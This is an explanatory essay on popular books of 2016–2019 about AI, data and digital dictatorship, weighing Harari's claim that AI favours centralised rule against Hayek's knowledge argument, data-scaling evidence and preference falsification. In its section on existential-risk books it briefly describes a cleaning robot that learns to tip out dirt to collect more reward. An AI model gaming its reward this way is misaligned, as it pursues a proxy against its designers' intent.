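# Data, AI and digital dictatorship in popular books of 2016–2019, and why existential-risk books said little about them

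## The books and the two debates about AI in 2016–2019

Between 2016 and 2019, several writers published popular books about how artificial intelligence (AI) and the mass collection of personal data would affect politics. The best known are the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff. Harari argued that AI could give dictatorships an advantage they lacked in the twentieth century. Zuboff argued that a handful of technology companies had gained a new kind of power over people's behavior and used it without democratic oversight.

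Over roughly the same years, a smaller group of philosophers and scientists wrote about another danger, that machines more capable than people might wipe out humanity or take control of its future. Both sets of books dealt with AI and human freedom, but the two debates were mostly separate, and the second group said little about the first group's arguments.

### Harari and Zuboff

Harari took a doctorate at Oxford in 2002 and teaches history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Sapiens*, a history of the human species, made him famous. He then wrote about the future in *Homo Deus* (English edition 2016) and the present in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018). *Yuval Noah Harari*, his author page at Penguin Random House, lists sales of 45 million copies in 65 languages, and the German bookseller Hugendubel gives a newer figure of more than 50 million. Both totals include *Sapiens* and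 his children's books, so they don't show how many people have read Harari on AI.

*Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) is the shortest statement of his political thesis. He adapted it from part of *21 Lessons* for the October issue of *The Atlantic*, which ran it in a series on whether democracy is dying. He warns of "digital dictatorships", in which a small elite uses centralised data and AI to monitor people, steer them and outcompete freer societies. By centralised data he means information about a great many people gathered in one place, under one owner or government. He is more careful about the present than the title suggests. He calls it debatable how far technology has caused liberalism's current troubles, and most of his claims are about the coming decades.

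Zuboff came to the subject through the workplace. She studied philosophy at Chicago and social psychology at Harvard, and began researching computers in the workplace in 1978, according to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. She later held a chair at Harvard Business School, from which she has retired. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which runs to about 700 pages, was published in German in October 2018 and in English in January 2019. *STS and Anthropological Perspectives on Zuboff's Surveillance Capitalism*, a review in a journal of science and technology studies, notes that the book had reached 17 languages within a year, but declines to treat it as a scientific publication. The number of translations has since risen to thirty, according to *Shoshana Zuboff*, a profile from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), whose board she chairs. Her American publisher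 calls the book an international bestseller but does not say how many copies it has sold.

"Surveillance capitalism" is Zuboff's name for an economic order in which companies use records of human behaviour as raw material for predictions, which they sell. She popularised the phrase but did not invent it, as a reviewer for the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, pointed out. Her main example is Google. The publisher's summary of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* on WorldCat contrasts the old fear of a "big brother" state with a "big other", a worldwide network of sensors and smart devices in private hands. Harari worries about both governments and companies, but the dictatorships he imagines have rulers who want obedience, whereas the companies Zuboff describes want revenue and don't much care what anyone believes.

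### Machine learning and the value of data

In these books, "AI" mostly means machine learning, a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. To build a junk mail filter, a programmer could list suspicious words by hand. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages that people have already sorted into junk and not junk, and feeds them to a program that contains a large set of adjustable numbers. The program guesses whether a message is junk, and a procedure compares the guess with the right answer and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next guess. After enough rounds, the filter can sort messages that were not among the examples.

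A program can learn to recognise junk mail without anyone understanding junk mail in detail, but someone has to supply the examples. More examples, and more varied ones, usually lead to better guesses. That is why the books of this period treat data as a source of power, much as older writers treated land or factories. The same method can use past behaviour to predict which customers will buy, which borrowers will default or, some fear, which citizens will make trouble.

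An AI's ability is less closely tied to data than some of the books imply. A prominent example in Harari's *Atlantic* essay is AlphaZero, a Google program that learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, without any record of human games. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can produce its own examples. Human behaviour has neither, so a company or government that wants to predict it has to watch people.

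### Five neighbouring books

Five other books in the same wave differ in how close they come to claiming that technology favours tyranny. Kai Strittmatter makes that claim about one country. Jamie Susskind and Amy Webb treat tyranny as a serious danger among several. Kai-Fu Lee and Cathy O'Neil have narrower complaints, Lee about jobs and wealth and O'Neil about unfair scoring.

Strittmatter was for many years the Beijing correspondent of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper. The title of *We Have Been Harmonised* (English edition 2019) plays on a Chinese euphemism in which posts deleted by censors are said to have been "harmonised". He announces "the return of totalitarianism under digital garb", a phrase quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, *We Have Been Harmonized*. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party once feared the internet but now embraces it, and expects big data and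 AI to speed up the economy and make its rule crisis-proof. This is close to Harari's thesis, but Strittmatter presents it as the rulers' own hope. A journalist's account of what a party believes can't show whether that hope is well founded.

Susskind, a British barrister, wrote *Future Politics* (2018) as political theory for general readers. He sorts the power of digital technology into three kinds. Force is technology that directly limits what people can do, such as a car that cannot exceed the speed limit. Scrutiny is gathering information about them. Perception-control is filtering what they see, as in a news feed. He expects all this power to collect "in the hands of the state and large tech companies", which puts him somewhere between Harari and Zuboff. Varghese (2026), in *Jamie Susskind. Future Politics*, thinks events have confirmed much of the diagnosis but finds the remedies underdeveloped.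 Susskind asks for transparent algorithms and a new separation of powers but does not say who would enforce either.

Webb, a futurist who teaches at New York University, published *The Big Nine* in March 2019. The nine are six American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple) and three Chinese ones (Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent). In her view, the American companies answer to the market and the Chinese ones to their government. Webb sees warning signs in the careless handling of users' data in the United States and in a Chinese "social credit" system that monitors how people behave, according to Maria Temming's *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence* in Science News. Webb describes three possible futures that run to 2069. In the worst, China builds an AI that controls most of the world's population, and finally uses another AI to exterminate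 its enemies, according to VentureBeat's review, *Amy Webb's The Big Nine predicts the impact of AI* (2019).

Webb reaches nearly the opposite practical conclusion from Zuboff. She calls the nine companies "our best hope for the future" and would strengthen the American ones to guard against a surveillance state on the Chinese model. Both writers fear the loss of freedom through data, but they disagree about whether Google is the problem or part of the defence.

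Lee trained as an AI scientist at Carnegie Mellon, ran Google's business in China and became one of the country's leading venture capitalists. In *AI Superpowers* (September 2018) he assumes, as Harari does, that whoever has the most data will have the best AI. He says that the age of discovery is over and that competent engineers with huge quantities of data now matter more than brilliant researchers. Chandler (2018) sums up the case for China in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*: the country has more than 800 million internet users, who do more of their daily business by phone than Americans do and seem less troubled about giving up privacy for convenience. Lee, who had a financial stake in the outcome, predicted that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

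Yet Lee draws no conclusion about tyranny. In a passage quoted on the blog Mal Warwick on Books, he describes the "real underlying threat" as mass unemployment and gaping inequality, leading to political collapse. He estimated that within ten to twenty years machines would be technically able to do 40 to 50 percent of American jobs.

O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* is the earliest of the five (September 2016) and the most concrete. O'Neil went from academic mathematics to Wall Street, then to data science, and took part in the Occupy Wall Street protests. She criticizes scoring systems already used to rate teachers, screen job applicants, price insurance or estimate whether a convict will offend again. The worst of them are opaque, work on a large scale and do damage. Scientific American's review, also titled *Weapons of Math Destruction*, repeats her figure for car insurance in Florida,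 where drivers with clean records and poor credit paid on average $1,552 more than drivers with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction.

She also describes how such a score can help bring about the reoffending it predicts. A convict from a poor neighbourhood scores as high risk and gets a longer sentence partly for that reason. He comes out with worse prospects, and if he offends again, that counts as a success for the model. The subtitle mentions a threat to democracy, but most of the cases concern inequality, and none of them requires a dictator. Harari still praised the book in the *Guardian*'s books of the year, as quoted on Penguin's page for the British paperback of *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

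### The political moment

These books reached readers who had recently believed that the internet would open closed societies. In 2000 President Bill Clinton got applause for comparing Chinese efforts to control the internet to nailing jello to a wall. The columnist Thomas Friedman called the internet a "nutcracker to open societies". Both remarks seemed dated by October 2019, when John Lanchester quoted them in a review of *The Great Firewall of China* for the London Review of Books.

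Confidence had begun to fail in 2013. That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing how the agency collected telephone records in bulk and obtained data from large internet companies. The documents showed that a democracy could build surveillance on a scale most of its citizens had not imagined. An internal Chinese Communist Party paper known as Document Number Nine also became public that year. In it, the Party's leadership described constitutional democracy, universal values and independent journalism as false trends and called for firmer guidance of opinion online.

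In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump. Harari read both votes as revolts by people who still had political power but feared that the economy no longer needed them. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Many people concluded that the company had swung the election, which is a much stronger claim than that it had misused the data. Journalists had meanwhile begun to write about facial recognition and social credit in China. They could draw on official documents such as the Chinese government's AI plan of 2017, which described future systems that would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help to keep society stable.

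The political events of these years probably did more to enlarge the books' audience than to shape their arguments. O'Neil published two months before Trump's election and eighteen months before the Cambridge Analytica reports. Zuboff had set out her "big other" in a 2015 article, and her book mentions Brexit and Trump only in passing, as Shivdeep Grewal observes in Blue Labyrinths' *Intimations of Dystopia*.

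### The existential-risk books

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. A dictatorship that never ended would count under the second part of this definition. The word "existential" also has a looser everyday sense that doesn't imply extinction. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses it this way on Hachette Book Group's page for Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, where he recommends the book as a warning of "existential dangers" to privacy and individuality.

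Four books brought the stricter idea to a wide public, two of them published just outside 2016–2019. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what happens when machines surpass humans in general intelligence, and whether they will save or destroy us, according to the description at Parnassus Books. The physicist Max Tegmark followed in August 2017 with *Life 3.0*, in which he asks readers what sort of future they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, built *Human Compatible* (October 2019) around the question "What if we succeed?", meaning in making machines more intelligent than ourselves. Russell also covers ways people already misuse AI, according to *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), an announcement from CHAI, the centre he directs.

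The last of the four, Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), is the broadest. Ord asks how likely humanity is to ruin its own future and what it should do about that, and he discusses AI as one danger alongside nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six, and the Notre Dame review of the book opens with that figure.

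Where these authors write about AI, their main concern is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. The goal a machine pursues may differ from the one its designer had in mind. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward for every load of dirt it picks up may learn to tip the dirt out and start again. This is a nuisance in a cleaning robot but could be a disaster in a system that can outwit its owners. Russell proposes building machines that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore keep deferring to them.

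A system can be aligned in this sense whether the goals are good or bad. A surveillance system that does exactly what a dictator intends is well aligned with the dictator. Harari made a related point when he wrote that we should fear AI because it will probably always obey its masters.

| Published | Author and book | Main worry or question |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | What happens when machines surpass human intelligence? |
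| 2016 (English) | Harari, *Homo Deus* | What becomes of people when algorithms know them better than they know themselves? |
| September 2016 | O'Neil, *Weapons of Math Destruction* | Opaque scoring systems that deepen inequality |
| August 2017 | Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | What sort of future do we want with AI? |
| 2018 | Harari, *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* | Digital dictatorship and economic irrelevance |
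| 2018 | Susskind, *Future Politics* | Power concentrated in the state and large companies |
| September 2018 | Lee, *AI Superpowers* | Chinese and American dominance, lost jobs, inequality |
| October 2018 (German), January 2019 (English) | Zuboff, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* | Private power to predict and shape behaviour |
| March 2019 | Webb, *The Big Nine* | Nine companies in control of AI, and Chinese domination |
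| 2019 (English) | Strittmatter, *We Have Been Harmonised* | Digital totalitarianism in China |
| October 2019 | Russell, *Human Compatible* | What if we succeed in building superhuman AI? |
| 2020 | Ord, *The Precipice* | How likely is humanity to destroy its own future? |

The two circles had ties to each other. Harari is now a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Susskind has held a fellowship at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, includes Webb in its guide to books. Tegmark warned in *Life 3.0* of a global surveillance state too powerful for anyone to topple. Ignorance of each other's subject therefore does little to explain the distance between them. Do the arguments that AI and concentrated data favour tyranny withstand the objections and the evidence available by 2026?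 And if they have some merit, why did writers who counted an endless dictatorship among the worst possible outcomes take so little notice of them?

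## The claim that AI gives dictatorships the better information system

Rulers have always wanted to know what their subjects are up to. Harari adds a claim about efficiency: a government that gathers all the information in one place may soon run its country better than a government that doesn't. A democracy could then fall behind even if nobody living in it wanted a dictator. In the *Atlantic* essay, Harari gets there in five steps:

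1. Democracy and dictatorship are two ways of processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place.
2. In the twentieth century nobody could process all the available information centrally and fast enough to decide well, so dispersed systems won. This is one reason the Soviet economy lagged so far behind the American one.
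3. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and machine learning works better when it has more information to analyse.
4. A government that disregards privacy can pool more information than one that respects it.
5. So the wish to concentrate everything in one place, once the main handicap of dictatorships, may become their decisive advantage.

Harari means the "may" seriously. In a September 2018 interview for National Geographic, *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?* (Worrall, 2018), he said that history swings like a pendulum, with distributed systems ahead in some periods and centralised ones in others. He said that what the Soviets couldn't do in 1960 might become possible in 2030, though this was "not a certainty". He was arguing against the comfortable belief that a law of nature makes distributed systems win under all conditions. It's easy to agree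 that no such law exists, but much harder to tell whether the pendulum is now swinging towards dictatorship.

### How the argument developed

The idea of politics as data processing comes from *Homo Deus*, where it is part of "Dataism", Harari's name for the belief that a thing's value lies in what it contributes to data processing. According to *The Data Religion*, Unearned Wisdom's chapter summary, Dataism treats capitalism and communism as rival processing systems, one distributed and the other centralised. Nat Eliason's page of excerpts from the book includes a passage that applies the idea to taxes. In it, Dataists argue for low taxes because heavy taxation builds up capital in the state's coffers, so a single processor, the government, has to make more and more of the decisions.

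At that stage Harari didn't think that having more data at the centre helped governments much. The National Security Agency might be spying on every word, he wrote, but the repeated failures of American foreign policy suggested that nobody in Washington knew what to do with all the data. By 2018 he had come to think that machines might be able to use it. *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship* (Gleiser, 2018) describes his gloomy 25-minute talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, in which he presented the control of data as a historical revolution on the scale of the control of land.

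Harari's main example in the *Atlantic* is medical. If an authoritarian government ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records with a central authority, he thinks it would gain an immense advantage in genetics and medical research over societies that keep medical data strictly private. More generally, he says that complete information on a billion people in one database will produce much better algorithms than partial information on a million.

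Harari considers whether blockchain might offset the centralising effect of AI. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain together without a central keeper, and it makes cryptocurrencies possible. He calls the technology embryonic and leaves the question open, pointing out that enthusiasts once expected the internet to free people from centralised systems too.

### Lee's version: data as the new oil

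Kai-Fu Lee made a similar argument about the advantage of data, but without the political claim. "If data is the new oil, China is the new OPEC," he said, referring to the cartel of oil-exporting countries, in a talk reported in Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* At a forum in China in September 2018, he compared the country to Saudi Arabia instead, according to Gao and Wu's *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (2018).

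The slogan rests on Lee's view that data now counts for more than brilliant researchers, because talent brings diminishing returns past a certain threshold, as he puts it in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *AI Superpowers Quotes*. He told the Stanford audience that the United States would struggle to keep its lead without another big breakthrough, while China had looser regulation and plenty of money. By his count, 48 percent of the previous year's AI venture capital had gone to China and 38 percent to American ventures. At New York University he predicted that China's sophistication in business AI could surpass America's in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*.

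The comparison between data and oil is weaker than it sounds. A company can copy data and use it repeatedly, whereas a barrel of oil burns only once. One barrel of oil is also about as good as another, but a billion records of lunch orders won't help a system read X-rays.

The data Lee describes also differ from those in Harari's argument. Coyne (2020), in *China’s oceans of everyday data*, quotes Lee on the "oceans of new data" that China's digital economy captures about its users, and notes that the advantage is in markets for consumer products. Companies collect these data to sell things, often in competition with one another. The data would support Harari's argument only if the government could combine them and use them to govern better.

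Still, the two writers share an assumption that later events can test. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes how people in policy circles reason about it. To them, China seems destined to win if data is the key resource, but the United States still has a chance if superior technology provides the edge.

### Hayek and the calculation debate

Harari's explanation of why the Soviet Union lost has a long history in economics, in the socialist calculation debate, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) retell in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialism could not plan efficiently because factories and machines would have no market prices without private ownership. He argued that a planner therefore could not tell whether a ton of steel was worth more in a bridge or in a tractor. In the 1930s Oskar Lange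 and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself.

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, challenged the condition "with enough information". In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) grants that experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, but argues that an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house has just come free. This knowledge is scattered among people who often disagree, and it goes out of date quickly.

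People with local knowledge also can't simply report it to the capital. Hayek argues that officials compiling statistics have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a particular decision may depend on those details. He concludes that the decision has to be left to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thinks prices give him about the right amount. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way the price goes up, and people who use tin start to use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the effects spread through the economy with hardly anyone needing to know why tin became scarcer.

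Later writers tie Hayek's argument to tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people can use but can't easily put into words. This only partly overlaps with the knowledge Hayek described. The shipper could tell a planner about the half-empty steamer if anyone asked in time, but a baker who can feel when the dough is ready may not be able to explain how.

The debate therefore turned up at least three separate obstacles to central planning. For Mises some of the necessary information never comes into existence. For Hayek it exists but can't reach the centre in usable form. The American economist Herbert Simon added in the 1950s that human minds can handle only so much of whatever does arrive. Harari writes as if Simon's obstacle were the whole story, since he says that nobody could process the available information fast enough. A faster processor removes that obstacle and leaves the other two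 standing. (Frightened people also tell the centre what it wants to hear, which is a separate objection.)

### The reply that computers change the answer

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most careful case that AI weakens Hayek's argument as well as Simon's. They are economists writing about companies, and they think AI turns local knowledge into something headquarters can collect. Software can read old paper records, learn rules of thumb that skilled workers never wrote down by analysing recordings of them, and find patterns that no human knew. Hayek's shopkeeper knew about spare stock and a customer's favourite ice cream. Walmart's headquarters in Arkansas can now work out much of this from sales data, and may know it better than the cashier.

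They put the argument into a model with a headquarters and a number of local managers, and ask who should own the assets, for instance the cafes in a chain. Central control lets headquarters coordinate the branches. Local control gives managers a stronger reason to put effort in, because they keep something valuable if they fall out with headquarters. Two quantities matter most. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the assets. The other, α, is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could get alone. If local knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is better, as Hayek would expect. If it can, and there are N branches of which headquarters is able to process K, then central ownership is sure to be better when

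λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a hypothetical chain of 100 cafes, managers could get half the value alone, so α is 0.5. If headquarters can keep track of only 10 cafes, coordination has to make effort about 15 times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership wins. If AI lets it track all 100, the threshold drops to about 1.5. Central ownership can also win below the threshold, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Harari's pendulum works in roughly this way, but under the formula processing power alone isn't enough. The gains from coordination also have to be large, and the local knowledge has to be transferable.

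The history of American retailing partly supports this. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retail has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. They link the wider rise in concentration to information technology, though they admit that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

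But all of this happened inside a market economy. Walmart's planners can look up what a truck or a warehouse costs because thousands of other firms are bidding for trucks and warehouses. If they stock the wrong things, customers go to another shop, and a chain that plans badly enough goes bankrupt. Walmart therefore avoids Mises's obstacle, but a government that tried to run a whole economy the way Walmart runs its stores would face it, and better computers wouldn't create the missing prices. In the model, headquarters and managers also decide by mutual agreement who owns what, which people living under a dictator can't do.

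In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb has "quibbles with the leap" from their model to command economies. He also thinks AI could promote decentralisation. Much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, in marketing and supply chains, is held at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI makes that knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He expects the tools to spread quickly, since by late 2024 some 40 percent of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI. This seems a more promising way to counter centralisation than the blockchain, though it depends on several competing suppliers staying in business.

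Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards too, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, but they still expect much more centralisation eventually. Neither side has shown which effect is larger, and the disagreement may matter less than it seems to on the narrower question of dictatorship. Acemoglu (2023) points out in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* that central planning has lost to markets both at reacting to rapid change and at innovating, and he sees economic and political costs even in benign centralisation. The distributed system that Harari wants to defend may also be centralising. In the Khaleej Times version of his essay, Acemoglu asks whether markets will go on using information in a decentralised way when two huge companies, Alphabet and Microsoft, are leading the development of AI.

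### Better predictions and better decisions

A government that managed to collect everything could predict a great deal, including how many people will take the eight o'clock bus, which clinics will run out of vaccine, and perhaps who will fall ill. But to decide what to do, somebody still has to choose which goals the predictions should serve. A town can't work out from bus data whether to buy more buses or spend the money on a hospital. Hayek makes a similar point when he describes the economic problem as serving ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know".

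One answer is that people's behaviour reveals what they want, and that machines are good at analysing behaviour. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) take this answer seriously in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*. Old bureaucracies sorted people into a few crude categories, while Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups and moves them as their tastes change. Such systems even pick up some tacit information, which is a point in Harari's favour. But their owners choose what the systems maximise. A social media company designs its algorithms to keep people scrolling, while Amazon focuses more on getting them to buy. A dictator could have an excellent system for maximising steel output, or his own years in office, without governing his subjects any better.

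Changing circumstances cause another difficulty. Hayek argues that economic problems arise only because things change, since otherwise last year's plan would still work. A machine-learning system learns from past examples. It can update quickly when new data arrive, but its owner's decisions also change the behaviour it has learned to predict. If a government sees flour sales rising and announces rationing, people will hoard flour, and the earlier sales figures become a poor guide to demand. In a passage of *Homo Deus* that Eliason quotes, Harari calls this the paradox of historical knowledge: knowledge that changes behaviour "quickly loses its relevance". He probably should have applied the paradox to dictators with databases, but he doesn't.

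Prediction is still useful to governments. An early warning of an epidemic, for example, is worth having whatever a government's aims. Prediction helps most when the goal is simple and conditions change little, so it may help a dictator's police more than his economy.

### What a billion people are worth

Harari is right that more data usually makes machine learning better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that performance follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same percentage. The error is proportional to N^(−b), where N is the amount of data and b measures how quickly the error falls as N grows.

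The values of b in this example are invented. Going from a million people to a billion multiplies N by 1,000. If b is 0.1, the error is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.1), or about 0.5. If b is 0.3, it is multiplied by about 0.13. In the table, the system is initially wrong 10 percent of the time. The table also includes a more realistic comparison, since China has only about four times as many people as the United States.

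| Value of b (illustrative) | Error with 1,000 times as many people | Error with 4 times as many people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 6.6% |

Harari compares a billion with a million, which makes the advantage look far bigger than it would be between the actual rivals. A gap between 10 percent and 8.7 percent gives some advantage, but a rival could easily overcome it with a better method or a faster computer.

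The formula also overstates the benefit of large databases, because it lets the error shrink towards zero. Some errors come from chance, and no amount of data will remove them. If half of the original 10 percent error comes from chance, a thousandfold increase in people reduces the total to 7.5 percent or 5.6 percent, depending on b. The formula also treats each person in N as adding equally useful information. Data from a billion people who shop with the same app may improve a system less than data from a smaller but more varied group, and a genetic database from one country can miss variants that are common elsewhere.

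His medical example is stronger than his general claim. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a database of a million people contains about 10 patients, too few to learn much from. A database of a billion contains about 10,000. For rare conditions, a larger database can reveal a cause that a smaller one would miss. Even then, it's unclear why one country would keep the benefit. Scientists publish results and companies sell drugs abroad, so a genetic discovery in Shanghai may soon help patients in Chicago. A government could try to keep its findings secret, but it would then lose much of the help of foreign scientists.

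Democracies and private companies can also build large databases. Harari himself puts Google and Facebook at the head of the race to accumulate data, alongside Baidu and Tencent in China. In 2018 Facebook had more than two billion users, more than the population of China. UK Biobank has collected DNA and health records from half a million volunteers and opened them to researchers around the world. The Nordic countries have long kept health registers that cover nearly everybody. A democracy can pool data by passing a law, asking for consent or paying people.

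Harari is still right that the difference favors dictatorships. Privacy laws block some large pools of data, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note, and a government that ignores these laws has one fewer obstacle. But Harari gives no reason to think the remaining difference is decisive.

### How the leading systems came about

The large language models of 2025 and 2026 fit poorly with the theory that whoever has the most personal data will have the best AI. Their developers first trained them on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, along with books and computer code. Anyone with a good internet connection can collect a lot of this, whether in Beijing or California. Developers then improved the models with human feedback and with data the models generated themselves. In mathematics and programming, for instance, a model can try a problem many times and then train on the attempts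 that a computer has checked and found successful, much as AlphaZero learned chess.

Computing power mattered at least as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that the computation used to train the most advanced systems has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. At that rate it multiplies by between 1,000 and 3,000 in five years, far faster than any country's population grows.

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind. Lee's two-year forecast failed, at least for the most capable systems, but his forecast of Chinese leadership within a decade has until 2028 to come true. He was also wrong that the age of discovery was over. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, more than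 a year before *AI Superpowers* came out.

This isn't a clean experiment, because the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China from October 2022, and Chinese companies might have done better without the restrictions. They still came close enough to show that Lee's respect for Chinese engineers wasn't foolish. Baillie Gifford (2023), an investment firm, recalls that he gave China a good chance of reaching its government's goal of global leadership in AI by 2030. But if a shortage of chips held China back, its vast supply of consumer data couldn't make up for that shortage.

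Data that only a few organisations hold still matter for narrower jobs. A bank needs records of past loans to predict defaults, and a police force that wants to recognise faces needs photographs with names attached. A state that collects such data without asking may well be better at watching people, but Harari's argument about efficiency depends on it being better at running a country.

### Harari's remedy

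Harari ends his essay by arguing that we should regulate the ownership of data, because data will replace land and machinery as the most important asset, and whoever controls its flow will hold the power. He advises readers who dislike the idea of a digital dictatorship to look for ways "to prevent too much data from being concentrated in too few hands" and to keep distributed data processing more efficient than centralised processing.

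Harari admits that regulating the ownership of data would be hard. Societies have thousands of years of practice in regulating land but very little in regulating data, which can move at the speed of light and which anyone can copy without limit. It isn't even obvious whether the data about a person's DNA should belong to that person, the government, a corporation or humanity as a whole. Nationalising data would curb the big companies, but it might put people at the mercy of a government that is too powerful. Most people hand over their data without resistance in return for free email and funny cat videos, and by the time they want to stop they may depend on the network for their health. Harari leaves the question to scientists, philosophers, lawyers and even poets.

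If pooled data do produce much better algorithms, a democracy that breaks up the pools makes itself less efficient and so hastens the defeat he fears, a further difficulty he doesn't spell out. His two pieces of advice are compatible only if distributed processing can provide most of the benefit without pooling the data. Some engineers have worked on this through methods such as federated learning, in which phones train a shared model on data that never leave the phone and send back only the adjustments. The company that runs the system still ends up with the model.

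Individual ownership may also give people less bargaining power than Harari hopes. In the illustration above, with b at 0.3 and a million people already in the database, adding one more person reduces the error by about three ten-millionths of its value. No company would pay much for that person's data or worry if the person refused, so people would have to bargain in groups. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention two ways to do this, without endorsing either: data trusts, which manage many people's data on their behalf, and schemes that treat supplying data as paid labour. They also mention rules that let users take their data to a competitor.

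These measures could help somewhat against a company whose strength lies in its customer records, but they would do much less against one that trains on public text and generates the rest of its data itself. Even if every citizen owned their medical records outright, such a company would still have its data centres, and its rivals would still have to raise the money to build their own.

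## The objection that repression spoils the data

The main reply to Harari is that repression damages the data he expects to make dictatorships strong. He assumes that a government that collects more information will know more, but people who live under a dictatorship have good reasons to hide what they think from it. They are careful about what they post, praise leaders they despise and avoid subjects that could get them into trouble. An AI trained on what they write learns from the pretence as well.

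### The dictator's information problem

A dictator wants to silence his opponents so that they can't organise, but he also wants to know how many there are and what is making them angry. These aims are hard to achieve together because the harder he punishes complaints, the fewer he hears, including complaints about things he could easily have fixed. Ronald Wintrobe, who studied the economics of dictatorship, called this the "dictator's dilemma", as Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) recall in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* In Wintrobe's account, repression leaves a ruler less secure because it hides discontent from him.

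The economist Timur Kuran called the citizens' side of this "preference falsification", which means saying in public something other than what one thinks, usually out of fear. It is somewhat worse for the data than silence, because it puts praise where an analyst might otherwise have noticed a gap.

Anger that nobody expresses can still bring down a government. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell mentions East Germany before the fall of the Berlin Wall and Tunisia before the Arab Spring. In such places a small incident can set off widespread protest, because people suddenly learn how many others agree with them.

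More data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 30 percent of a population oppose the regime and two thirds of them hide it, so only 10 percent of people express opposition. A government that analyses a random sample of a million people will find about 10 percent opposed, with a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. Analysing a billion people would shrink the margin to about 0.002 points, but the estimate would still be about 10 percent, a third of the true figure.

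Officials could correct the figure by multiplying it by three only if they knew that two thirds of opponents were hiding their views, and the posts don't contain that information. If half the population opposed the regime and four in five opponents hid it, the posts would also show 10 percent. So when expressed opposition falls after a crackdown, the government can't tell from the posts whether people like it more or fear it more.

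The shares in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. The results support the view that surveillance chills political speech by showing people how capable of repression the state is. As the title suggests, the people who go quiet are the informed, whose opinions would probably teach a ruler the most. But this kind of experiment measures only the extra silence that surveillance causes, not how many people were already keeping quiet.

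Rulers have long known about the problem and have found ways to reduce it. Farrell mentions opinion polls that only officials may read, and systems for petitioning the government. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), China also leaves its internet open enough to inform the central government, while blocking its use as a "liberation technology".

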